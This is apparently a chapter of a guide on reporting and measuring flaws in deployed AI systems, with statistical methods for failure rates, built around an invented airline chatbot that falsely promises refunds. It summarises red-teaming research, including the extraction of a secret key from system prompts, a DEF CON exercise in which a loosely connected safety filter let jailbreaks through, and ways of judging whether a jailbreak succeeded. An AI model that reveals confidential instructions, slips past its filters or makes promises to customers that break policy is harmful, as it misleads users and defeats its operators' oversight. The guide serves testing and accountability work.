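> On 14 September 2026, I told the assistant in your website's chat that I had booked three days earlier, and it told me I would get a full refund. Your refund policy, as published that day, allows refunds only within 24 hours of booking.

This is a possibility claim, and the saved conversation is enough to support it. To turn it into a rate claim, the customer has to describe a group of conversations that someone else could recreate:

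> In new conversations, when a customer says they booked more than 24 hours ago, gives no special reason for a refund and asks whether they can have one, the assistant promises a refund in [number] of [number] trials.

She fills in the two numbers after testing. The other conditions prevent arguments later. "New conversations" rules out the influence of earlier messages. "More than 24 hours ago" means the policy's refund deadline has passed in every test. "No special reason" excludes cases such as a cancelled flight, when the airline may owe a refund even after its usual deadline. She still needs a rule for what counts as a promise, because an answer such as "you should be eligible" could count either way.

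The claim also covers only this airline's website, not other products that use the same model. Professional researchers often generalise too far. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 34 (47%) wholly, partly or probably generalised from the models tested to others without enough evidence.

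### The configuration record

The configuration is everything about the system, apart from the user's messages, that was in effect when it produced the output. It includes the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model, and any memory, which is information the product carries over from earlier conversations.

The table shows a record that the invented airline customer could make from home.

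| Item | Entry in the invented report | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | Chat window on the airline's website, desktop browser, not logged in | The website and the app may run different systems |
| Exact model identifier | Unknown; customers can't see it | Versions with similar names can behave differently |
| Date and time | 14 September 2026, 10:05 to 10:09 UTC | Helps to establish which release was running |
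| System prompt | Unknown | It may contain an outdated refund policy |
| Sampling settings | Unknown; customers can't change them | They affect how often an unlikely answer appears |
| Tools | Unknown; no booking reference given and no look-up visible | The assistant may have retrieved a wrong page or booking record |
| Filters | Unknown; no warning or blocked message appeared | A filter may have missed or altered the answer |
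| Memory | New private window, no account | Details from earlier chats can affect the answer |
| Conversation history | Complete transcript attached | An earlier message may have led to the promise |
| Location | Dublin, Ireland | Laws and versions of the product can differ by country |
| Session identifier | Reference number from the end of the chat | The airline can find the conversation in its logs |

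The complete transcript matters more than a screenshot of the worst answer, because a screenshot could leave out earlier messages that change how the answer should be judged. If the customer had written earlier in the chat that staff had approved her refund, the assistant's promise would be a different and perhaps understandable mistake.

An airline that keeps detailed logs may be able to use the session identifier to look up details the customer may not know, such as the model, system prompt and tools involved. The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted a better way to provide the identifier than a text box, such as an automatically generated link. The customer should remove the identifier and her booking details from any copy she sends to a public database.

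Testers who use a programming interface, or API, can record more because they send each request themselves. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked several models to pick six numbers out of 49 and kept a good record of the calls. They made all the calls on 1 September 2026 between 09:05 and 09:08 UTC, with one message per call and no earlier conversation. The record lists the address that received each request, the model name they asked for and the name that came back, which stayed the same across all 200 calls to each system. They sent no temperature or other sampling settings, and recorded these as unknown because the providers don't disclose their defaults. They also note that one system, sonar, looks up information by default, though they hadn't asked it to.

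Even this record doesn't always identify the exact version of a model. For one system, the requested and returned names were both "mistral-large-latest". A name ending in "latest" presumably switches to a newer version when one comes out, so someone who uses it a few months later may reach a different model. The date and time are then the best remaining evidence of which version was used.

### Why a model's name is not enough

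Published research often omits the details needed to identify a model. Evertz and colleagues had two reviewers assess each of 72 papers. The reviewers judged that 53 (73.6%) gave too little information to identify the model precisely, and that another nine had the problem in part. None of the papers discussed the problem. The standard was strict, since a paper could name its model and still fail by omitting the dated version (or "snapshot") or the level of compression. But an engineer needs these details to repeat a test.

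Evertz and colleagues tested how much such details matter. They put a secret key in a model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and attacked it about 1,000 times with 16 kinds of prompt. The attacks extracted the key 4.63% of the time on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on another. A report that gave a success rate for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" without naming the snapshot could have been wrong by a factor of more than three.

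The differences were not always meaningful. Two snapshots of GPT-4o had success rates of 0.10% and 0.20%, or about one success against two. These are old models, and the researchers present their experiments as illustrations, not as estimates of how much versions usually differ. Still, the possibility of a difference is reason enough for a reporter to record the full identifier, which takes seconds.

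The effect can also appear in a system's ordinary work. An earlier study had used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts on X. Evertz and colleagues repeated part of it with three models from the GPT-4 line, which caught 82%, 62% and 41% of the hateful posts. In one example, an older version labelled an insult aimed at unvaccinated people as hate, but a newer one labelled it as only toxic. If someone reported that "GPT-4" misses hate speech, the developer would need to know which version they had used to check the claim.

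People who run a downloadable model themselves have more to record. They often use a quantised copy, whose numbers have been rounded to save memory. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7b that were set up differently, and the attacks succeeded 15.49% of the time on one and 58.16% on the other. For downloadable models, the researchers recommend linking to the source and stating the exact revision, the level of quantisation, any further training, the prompt format and the sampling settings.

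### How the parts are connected

A correct list of a system's components can still leave out the cause of a flaw. At DEF CON in 2024, participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful prompts and answers. While processing the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected the two more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, it triggered a new prompt to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal.

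According to McGregor and colleagues, this made the system more susceptible to jailbreaks, and many of the flaw reports reflected it directly or indirectly. Participants couldn't see how the parts were connected. A participant who wrote "OLMo with WildGuard" would have been right, but an engineer could have connected the same two models in a way that guaranteed a refusal, and found far fewer failures.

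The difference is especially important when outputs vary. A fixed refusal gives the same result every time the filter detects a harmful request, but if the system adds instructions to the prompt instead, the model can still produce a harmful answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter catches 95 of 100 harmful requests and the model answers the five it misses. With fixed refusals, five harmful answers get through. If the model instead receives added instructions and fails to follow them in 10% of the 95 cases, the same model and filter let through another 9.5 on average, nearly tripling the total to 14.5.

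McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document how the whole system performs, not just the model. So reporters should describe what they saw and be cautious about blaming any one part of the system. The airline customer can write that no filter visibly blocked the promise, but she can't know whether the airline's filter failed or it had none.

### Marking what an outsider cannot know

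In the airline example, five of the eleven entries are wholly or mostly unknown, which is normal for a closed product. The airline can fill some gaps from its own records. It may have to ask the model's developer about others, because it could be renting the model without knowing exactly how the developer runs it.

API access doesn't always let users control a model's settings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran the same task three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements they tested.

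"Unknown" is more useful with a few words of explanation, because a gap can have different causes:

- "Unknown, not shown" means that the product hides the information, so the recipient should look in its own records.
- "Default, value not disclosed" means that the reporter left the setting alone.
- "Not recorded" means that the reporter could have noted it but didn't, so it may be worth asking whether she still has the browser history or an email receipt.
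- "Unconfirmed" suits second-hand information, such as a news article that names the model behind the airline's assistant.

A reporter who doesn't know which model an assistant uses can't reliably find out by asking it. The reply is generated output and may be wrong, as may the assistant's account of its system prompt. The reporter can include the reply in the transcript but shouldn't copy it into the model identifier field.

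A wrong guess is worse than a blank field because it can lead an engineer to test the wrong system, where the flaw may not appear.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

Deployed systems' outputs often vary even when testers are able to set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding).

One cause is rounding. A model's scores depend on a vast number of additions, and computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

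The order of the additions can change because servers process requests from several users together, in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions, so the number of other people using the service can slightly alter the scores for one person's prompt. The same token usually still scores highest, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

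Thinking Machines disputes a common explanation for varying outputs, arguing that the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish isn't the main cause. Its researchers repeated the same large calculation 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. A server that received the same set of requests would also produce the same outputs, but a user controls only one of those requests.

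The researchers then gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in eight. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

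The change made the software slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two modified versions. A reporter also can't make this change to someone else's server.

The result comes from one prompt and one model, but it fits with other evidence. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers ran one prompt through another Qwen model at temperature zero, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the text changed from the 58th token onwards. It stayed the same in the other three batches, including two larger batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts. The experiment shows that changing the batch alone can alter an answer, but not how often this happens.

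In a larger test, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, reran 700 prompts, spread across seven defences, with greedy decoding and identical text. Of the responses, 6.3% differed from the originals. The typical differing pair matched for 448 characters before splitting into two different but coherent answers.

Commercial services also vary, some more than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a test that sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero to two Anthropic models. Outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Batches may not be the only reason. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different chips, and that differences in hardware and software can also change the scores.

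Most of these studies compared texts, and different texts can give the same answer. Queens is part of New York City, for example, so outputs naming either one as Feynman's birthplace are consistent. For a flaw report, it matters more whether the reported behaviour appears in one run and not in another. *The Instability of Safety* came closer to measuring this by testing whether a model's decision to refuse a request changed between runs. Decisions still flipped at temperature zero, at an average rate of 7.8%, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1.

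Testing only at temperature zero can also give a misleading rate. Suppose one token decides the answer, as in the painkiller example. If the token that leads to a false refund promise has a probability of 0.1 at the website's normal setting, a test at zero will almost never produce it, and a tester might report that the flaw doesn't exist. If its probability is 0.6, the test will produce a false promise in nearly every conversation, although customers would see one in only six out of ten. Testers who want to know what customers experience should use the settings customers get, even if they have to record those settings as unknown, and list any results at temperature zero separately.

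## Measuring how often the behaviour occurs

The airline customer's rate claim still has two blanks, the number of false promises and the number of trials. A trial is one run of one prompt that yields one output, which here means one new conversation. She should decide how to run the test before she sees any results, because choices made afterward, such as when to stop, can inflate the rate even if she is honest.

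### Planning the test

The customer can follow six steps:

1. Write out every prompt she will use.
2. Decide how many times to run each one.
3. Decide when to stop, for example after 200 conversations, whatever they show.
4. Run each trial in a new conversation, with the same configuration as far as she can control it.
5. Keep every output, including the correct answers.
6. Report the number of false promises, the number of trials and an interval that shows how uncertain the rate is.

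She also needs a rule for chats that end in an error message. The chat may have crashed by accident or a filter may have blocked the answer, so it is safest to count these chats separately and report the number.

The conversation that prompted the complaint doesn't belong in the count. The user is testing only because it went wrong, so including it adds a guaranteed failure. If three of ten new chats contain false promises, the rate is 30%. Including the original chat would make it 4 of 11, or 36%.

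Most of these steps also appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to start with a small trial, run each item several times, keep complete logs and report the uncertainty. The guidance is mainly for testing what a model can do, and it excludes attempts to break a system's safeguards and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. Most flaw reports involve one or the other, but the advice is still sensible for them.

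### What three false promises in ten trials show

In the invented example, the customer asks the same question in ten new chats and gets three false promises, so the observed rate is 30%. The true rate is the share of false promises she would get if she kept asking indefinitely under the same conditions.

The binomial model describes how far the two can differ. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *x* false promises in *n* trials is

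$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

where the first term counts the ways to arrange *x* false promises among *n* trials. With a true rate of 15%, ten trials would produce three or more false promises about 18% of the time. The customer's result is therefore compatible with a true rate half as high as the one she saw.

The statistical model applies only if each trial has one of two results, every trial has the same chance of a false promise, and no trial affects another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) treats repeated outputs from a fixed language model, prompt and settings as trials of this kind. The assumptions are reasonable for separate chats, but they can fail if the product remembers earlier conversations, the airline updates the assistant during the test, or the software stores an answer and reuses it when anyone repeats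 the question. At temperature zero, ten outputs may be near-copies and contain little more information than one.

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that, over many repeated studies, would contain the true rate 95% of the time. The simplest method uses the normal approximation:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, and the square root is its standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from one study to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this approach when most published test results for language models had no error bars, but he was writing about tests with many questions. With ten trials and no false promises, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten correct answers don't prove that the flaw never occurs.

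Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how inaccurate the formula is on small samples. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation when samples are large.) They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 trials, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

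They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval consists of every candidate rate *p* that lies close enough to the observed rate:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The expected spread on the right depends on the candidate rate. The normal formula uses the observed rate instead, so the spread vanishes when that rate is zero. Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the two limits:

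$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 3 false promises in 10 trials, the Wilson interval is centred on 0.356 and extends 0.248 in each direction, from about 11% to 60%. The customer could write "3 of 10 trials, 95% Wilson interval 11% to 60%". A Bayesian interval that starts with every rate equally likely is almost the same, at 11% to 61%. For the parent who got one dangerous painkiller answer in ten, the Wilson interval is about 2% to 40%.

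A tester can estimate in advance how many trials a narrower interval needs. For a margin of *w* either side of an expected rate *p*, the number is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{z^2p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

If the expected rate is 15%, estimating it with a margin of error of five percentage points takes about 196 independent trials. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

### When to use the exact interval

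The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. For 3 false promises in 10 trials, the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of three or more would be 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of three or fewer would be 2.5%. The table compares the methods for ten trials.

| Occurrences in 10 trials | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
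|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 1 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which they consider wider than necessary. Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) chose the exact interval in *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, which studies attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a processor's work, such as timing. They describe the exact interval as the most efficient of the methods that are accurate at any sample size. In one experiment, the interval for the attack's success rate was 77% to 98% after 35 simulated attacks and 83% to 96% after 100.

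These preferences reflect different standards of accuracy. A Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average across the possible true rates, whereas an exact interval contains it at least 95% of the time whatever the true rate is. The difference can be large for rare behaviour. If the true rate is just under 1.8%, a Wilson interval from ten trials contains it only about 84% of the time, because a single occurrence puts the lower limit above that rate. The exact interval contains it about 99% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so rates this low had little effect on the results.

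The Wilson interval is a good default for a flaw report. The exact interval is better when the behaviour occurred only once or twice, or when someone will treat either end of the interval as a guarantee, for example under a contract that caps a system's error rate.

### How many trials it takes to see the behaviour once

An engineer who receives the customer's report may first want to see a false promise for themselves. If each trial has a probability *p* of producing one, it has a probability 1 − *p* of not doing so. For independent trials, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of *k* trials without a false promise is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The chance of at least one is therefore

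$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, this expression has to be at least 0.95, which means

$$k\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| True rate per trial | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one occurrence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Li and colleagues list 4, 28, 58 and 298 trials for ruling out rates of 50%, 10%, 5% and 1% with 95% confidence. Each number is slightly too low under their formula. At a rate of 50%, for example, four trials give only 93.75% confidence (1 − 0.5⁴).

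The engineer should base the number of attempts on the low end of the customer's interval. At the customer's observed rate of 30%, nine attempts would probably be enough to see the flaw. But at the interval's lower limit of 11%, nine attempts would miss it about 35% of the time, and the engineer would need 26 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### What a run without the flaw can rule out

Suppose the engineer asks the question 20 times and gets 20 correct answers. The flaw may still exist, but 20 correct answers would be unlikely if it were common. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a run without any false promises has a 5% chance:

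$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is roughly

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 20 trials, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact equation gives 13.9%. For 100 trials, they give 3% and 2.95%. The shortcut is poor for very small samples. After five trials, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, though five correct answers rule out little by either calculation.

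The bound is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper limit. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end and gives an upper limit closer to 3.7/*n*. A report should state which one it uses. Either bound applies only to the prompts and configuration tested.

### Repeating one prompt and testing many

Ten chats that all ask the same question measure the rate only for that question. The customer's claim is wider, because it covers every ordinary request for a late refund. Customers will phrase these requests in many ways, and the assistant may handle some phrasings much worse than others.

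Suppose, as an extreme case, that 10% of possible wordings always produce a false promise and the other 90% never do. The average rate is 10%, so a tester using the formula above might expect 29 trials to be enough. But a tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it 29 times has only a 10% chance of seeing the flaw, while one who tries 29 different wordings once each has a 95% chance.

In the invented example, the customer writes 40 wordings and asks each in five new chats. She gets 30 false promises in 200 trials, a rate of 15%, spread unevenly across the wordings:

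| False promises in five trials | Number of wordings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 27 |

If she treats the 200 outputs as independent, the Wilson interval is 10.7% to 20.6%. That is too narrow for a claim about customers' questions in general, because five outputs from one wording tend to agree. If the first four fail, the fifth probably will too, so it adds little information.

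Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the estimate. For *m* outputs per wording and a within-prompt correlation ρ, it is

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

The correlation is 0 if two outputs from the same wording are no more alike than two from different wordings, and 1 if a wording always gives the same result. The table implies a value close to 0.5. At 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 outputs contain about as much information as 67 independent trials. The Wilson interval for a rate of 15% with that sample size is 8.4% to 25.5%.

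A tester can also calculate the correction directly from the data. With Miller's method, clustered standard errors, the tester adds up the differences between each group's outputs and the overall average, then squares each total. Outputs in a group that differ from the average in the same direction therefore count for more. For the customer's results, this raises the standard error from 2.5 percentage points to 4.3.

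Miller found adjustments of this size in real tests. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems each given in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the simple one. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, it was 3.05 times the simple one. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, makes the same kind of correction for repeated outputs. But the correction needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations with small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals still contained the true rate less often than they should, and only a Bayesian model of the groups performed well.

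### Why more wordings usually help more than more repeats

With *M* wordings and *R* outputs from each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{\rho}{M}+\frac{1-\rho}{MR}\right]$$

The first part comes from differences between wordings and the second from chance variation within each wording. Adding wordings reduces both parts, but repeating each wording more times reduces only the second. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar division for tests in which a model scores the outputs.

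The table applies this formula to different ways of spending 200 trials, assuming the same observed rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.5.

| Wordings × outputs from each | Equivalent independent trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| 100 × 2 | 133 | 9.9% to 22.0% |
| 40 × 5 | 67 | 8.4% to 25.5% |
| 20 × 10 | 36 | 6.8% to 29.9% |
| 10 × 20 | 19 | 5.1% to 36.6% |

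However many times the customer repeated the 40 wordings, she would get at most the equivalent of 80 independent trials (40 divided by 0.5). Five outputs per wording already give her the equivalent of 67, so she would gain little from asking each one another 50 times. Asking 80 wordings once each would work just as well.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. One plan was to ask each question three times. Another was to add new questions first and then vary the wording of the instructions. The first plan had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the second.

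Differences between exam questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in Messing's estimate, and the wording of the instructions accounted for under 3%. A customer who writes 40 versions of "Can I have my money back?" may therefore learn less than she hopes. She should vary the things that differ among real customers, such as how long ago they booked, how much background they give and whether they ask politely or angrily. If the wordings make no difference, the correlation is close to zero and using many of them does no harm.

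Some repetition is still useful, because with one output per prompt a tester can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier research on prompts for confusing the two. A tester also can't measure the rate for a particular prompt without repeating it. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the estimated rates stabilised only after the researchers took more samples.

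Running each prompt a few times can give a good estimate of the overall failure rate but miss many prompts that sometimes fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on two small models, first five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall rate of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both tests (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the five-run test, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the longer test.

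Five outputs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, but they were a poor basis for deciding which prompts were safe. Some of the later failures may also be scoring mistakes, because an automated judge labelled the responses and had more chances to be wrong over 150 outputs. Similarly, the airline customer's estimate of 15% may be sound, but she shouldn't tell the airline that 27 of her wordings are safe.

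### Which prompts the interval covers

A tester also has to decide whether the rate describes only the prompts in the test or similar prompts in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider group of questions the set represents.

The customer's interval depends on which rate she wants. For exactly these 40 wordings, it is about 11.5% to 18.5%. She tested them all, so only the chance variation within each wording adds uncertainty, not the differences between wordings. For similar wordings in general, the interval is the 8.4% to 25.5% above. Treating the 200 outputs as independent gives an interval that is too wide for the first rate and too narrow for the second.

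Even the widest interval is calculated as if the 40 wordings were a random sample from a larger group, but the customer made them up. If her questions are more confusing than those of ordinary customers, no formula can correct the rate. The airline could draw a random sample from its own chat logs.

### Stopping early and picking the worst prompt

Repeating a test until a flaw appears exaggerates the flaw's rate, even when the counts are accurate, because every such series ends with a failure. The customer does this by opening one chat after another, getting a false promise in the fourth and reporting a rate of one in four.

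The size of the exaggeration follows from the chance of stopping at each trial. If the true rate is *p* and the first false promise comes in trial *N*, the average value of the reported rate, 1/*N*, is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

If the true rate is 15%, the average reported rate is 33%. About 15 in 100 testers would get a false promise in their first chat and could report a rate of 100%.

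The simplest remedy is to use the search only to show that the behaviour can occur, then run a fixed number of new trials and report the rate from those alone. A tester who prefers to stop after a planned number of occurrences, *r*, can estimate the rate as (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1) instead of *r*/*N*, where *N* is the total number of trials and *r* is at least two. If the third false promise comes in the 18th chat, the estimate is 2 in 17, or 12%, rather than 3 in 18. Checking the interval after every trial and stopping once it looks convincing causes a similar problem, because a chance run of failures can end the test while the estimate is misleading.

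Choosing a prompt after seeing the results can mislead even more. With 40 wordings, a few are likely to have high failure rates by luck. Even if every wording had the same true rate of 15%, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one failed three or more times out of five, an apparent rate of at least 60%. Two of the customer's wordings produced a false promise in all five trials, but reporting that one of them "works 100% of the time" could overstate its true rate.

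She can still report a worst case if she tests it again. Suppose she picks one of the two wordings, asks it in 20 new chats and gets 14 false promises. She can report 14 of 20, or 70%, with a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. She leaves the original five trials out of the count and explains that she chose the wording because it did worst in an earlier test of 40.

NAAIMES similarly advises that testers who tune their prompts should do so on one set of items and take the final results from another set, which they haven't looked at during tuning.

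Selecting prompts by their predicted risk is still a good way to find failures. Broadwater and Broadwater used the results of five runs per prompt to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail in the longer test. On the Qwen model, 40.8% of the tenth they ranked riskiest failed, compared with 16% overall. Ranking the prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. The airline could use the same approach to decide which questions to investigate next. But it shouldn't add those trials to the original 200 and calculate one rate, because it would have chosen the extra questions for being likely to fail.

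### Where current guidance differs

There is no single standard for intervals on AI test results. The main disagreements are about small samples and how much statistical modelling a test needs.

Miller advises using normal-approximation intervals, adjusted for clustering when questions are related, and considers more complicated methods unnecessary for most large tests. Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, since the alternatives are as easy to use and perform no worse on large samples. Their argument is stronger for flaw reports, which often involve ten or twenty trials. Miller's point about clustering still applies, because a Wilson interval that treats repeated answers as independent can also be too narrow.

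NIST favours more statistical modelling for broad claims and demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's performance together. On results from 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals than simpler methods for accuracy on the wider group of questions, though NIST acknowledges that it requires more assumptions about the data. It makes sense for an organisation that compares many systems on the same benchmark, but is probably excessive for a customer with 40 questions about refunds.

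NAAIMES allows standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals without recommending one over the others, and doesn't cover how to interpret results. It builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems and includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

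A reporter doesn't have to settle these disputes. The airline customer can attach a table with one row per wording, giving the exact text, the number of trials and the number of false promises. If the airline's engineers prefer another interval, they can calculate it from the table.

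## Deciding which outputs count as the flaw

Changing the judge, the person or software that decides which outputs count as the flaw, can change a success rate dramatically. In the airline customer's 200 chats, the judge counted 30 false promises. If 12 of them only told her "you should be eligible for a refund", a stricter judge would count 18, and the rate would fall from 15% to 9% without any change in the assistant.

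### The same requests under different judges

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three automated judges. They took 50 harmful requests from a public test set and sent them to three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), both unchanged and with eight kinds of jailbreak. The judges worked in different ways:

- Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.
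- A classifier trained on human preferences gave answers a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counted.
- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, followed a published rubric. It checked whether the answer was a refusal, which scores zero, and otherwise rated how specific and how convincing it was, each from 1 to 5. The combined score runs from 0 to 1 and had to exceed 0.5, so under the published formula an answer rated 3 for both narrowly fails.

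In a separate experiment, the researchers sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times, at the default temperature of the software they used.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
| Model with rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

These percentages are shares of requests, not of answers. The 100% means every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the answers the researchers read were incoherent text containing words from the request. When the researchers sent each request only once, Llama 2's rate was 0% with all three judges.

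None of the four figures is an established true rate. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked the rubric judge against independent labels, and the manual review relied on one author's subjective judgement. That author largely agreed with the rubric judge about the requests the judge had counted as successes, which is some evidence that the rubric came closer to the true rate than the keyword list.

The judges' results differed even more for a jailbreak based on translation. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of the 150 combinations of request and model as successes, while the rubric counted 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it. For another jailbreak, though, the rubric was more lenient than the classifier, counting 56 successes in 150 where the classifier counted none. A recipient therefore can't convert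 one judge's rate into another's by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Writing the rule before scoring

A reporter can make the count checkable in five steps:

1. Write the scoring rule before looking at the outputs.
2. Add borderline examples, with a decision for each.
3. Have two people label a subset of the outputs without seeing each other's labels.
4. Measure how well they agree, then settle the disagreements.
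5. Attach a label to every output in the report.

As with the test plan, setting the rule in advance keeps the results from influencing it. If the rule doesn't cover an answer, the reporter can amend the rule, but should then rescore every answer and mention the change.

The airline customer's rule might be to count an answer if a reasonable customer would take it to mean that the airline will refund a booking made more than 24 hours ago. The table gives invented borderline answers.

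| Answer | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You should be eligible for a full refund." | Yes | A customer would rely on it |
| "We don't usually refund after 24 hours, but I've approved yours." | Yes | The promise overrides the refusal |
| "I've passed your request to our refunds team." | No | It doesn't predict the decision |
| "You can't have a refund, because the limit is 48 hours." | No | It is a different mistake, to report separately |

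The rule also has to match the policy that the behaviour supposedly violates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A judge could follow its instructions on every answer to such prompts and still report a high rate of violations when the answers don't break the policy.

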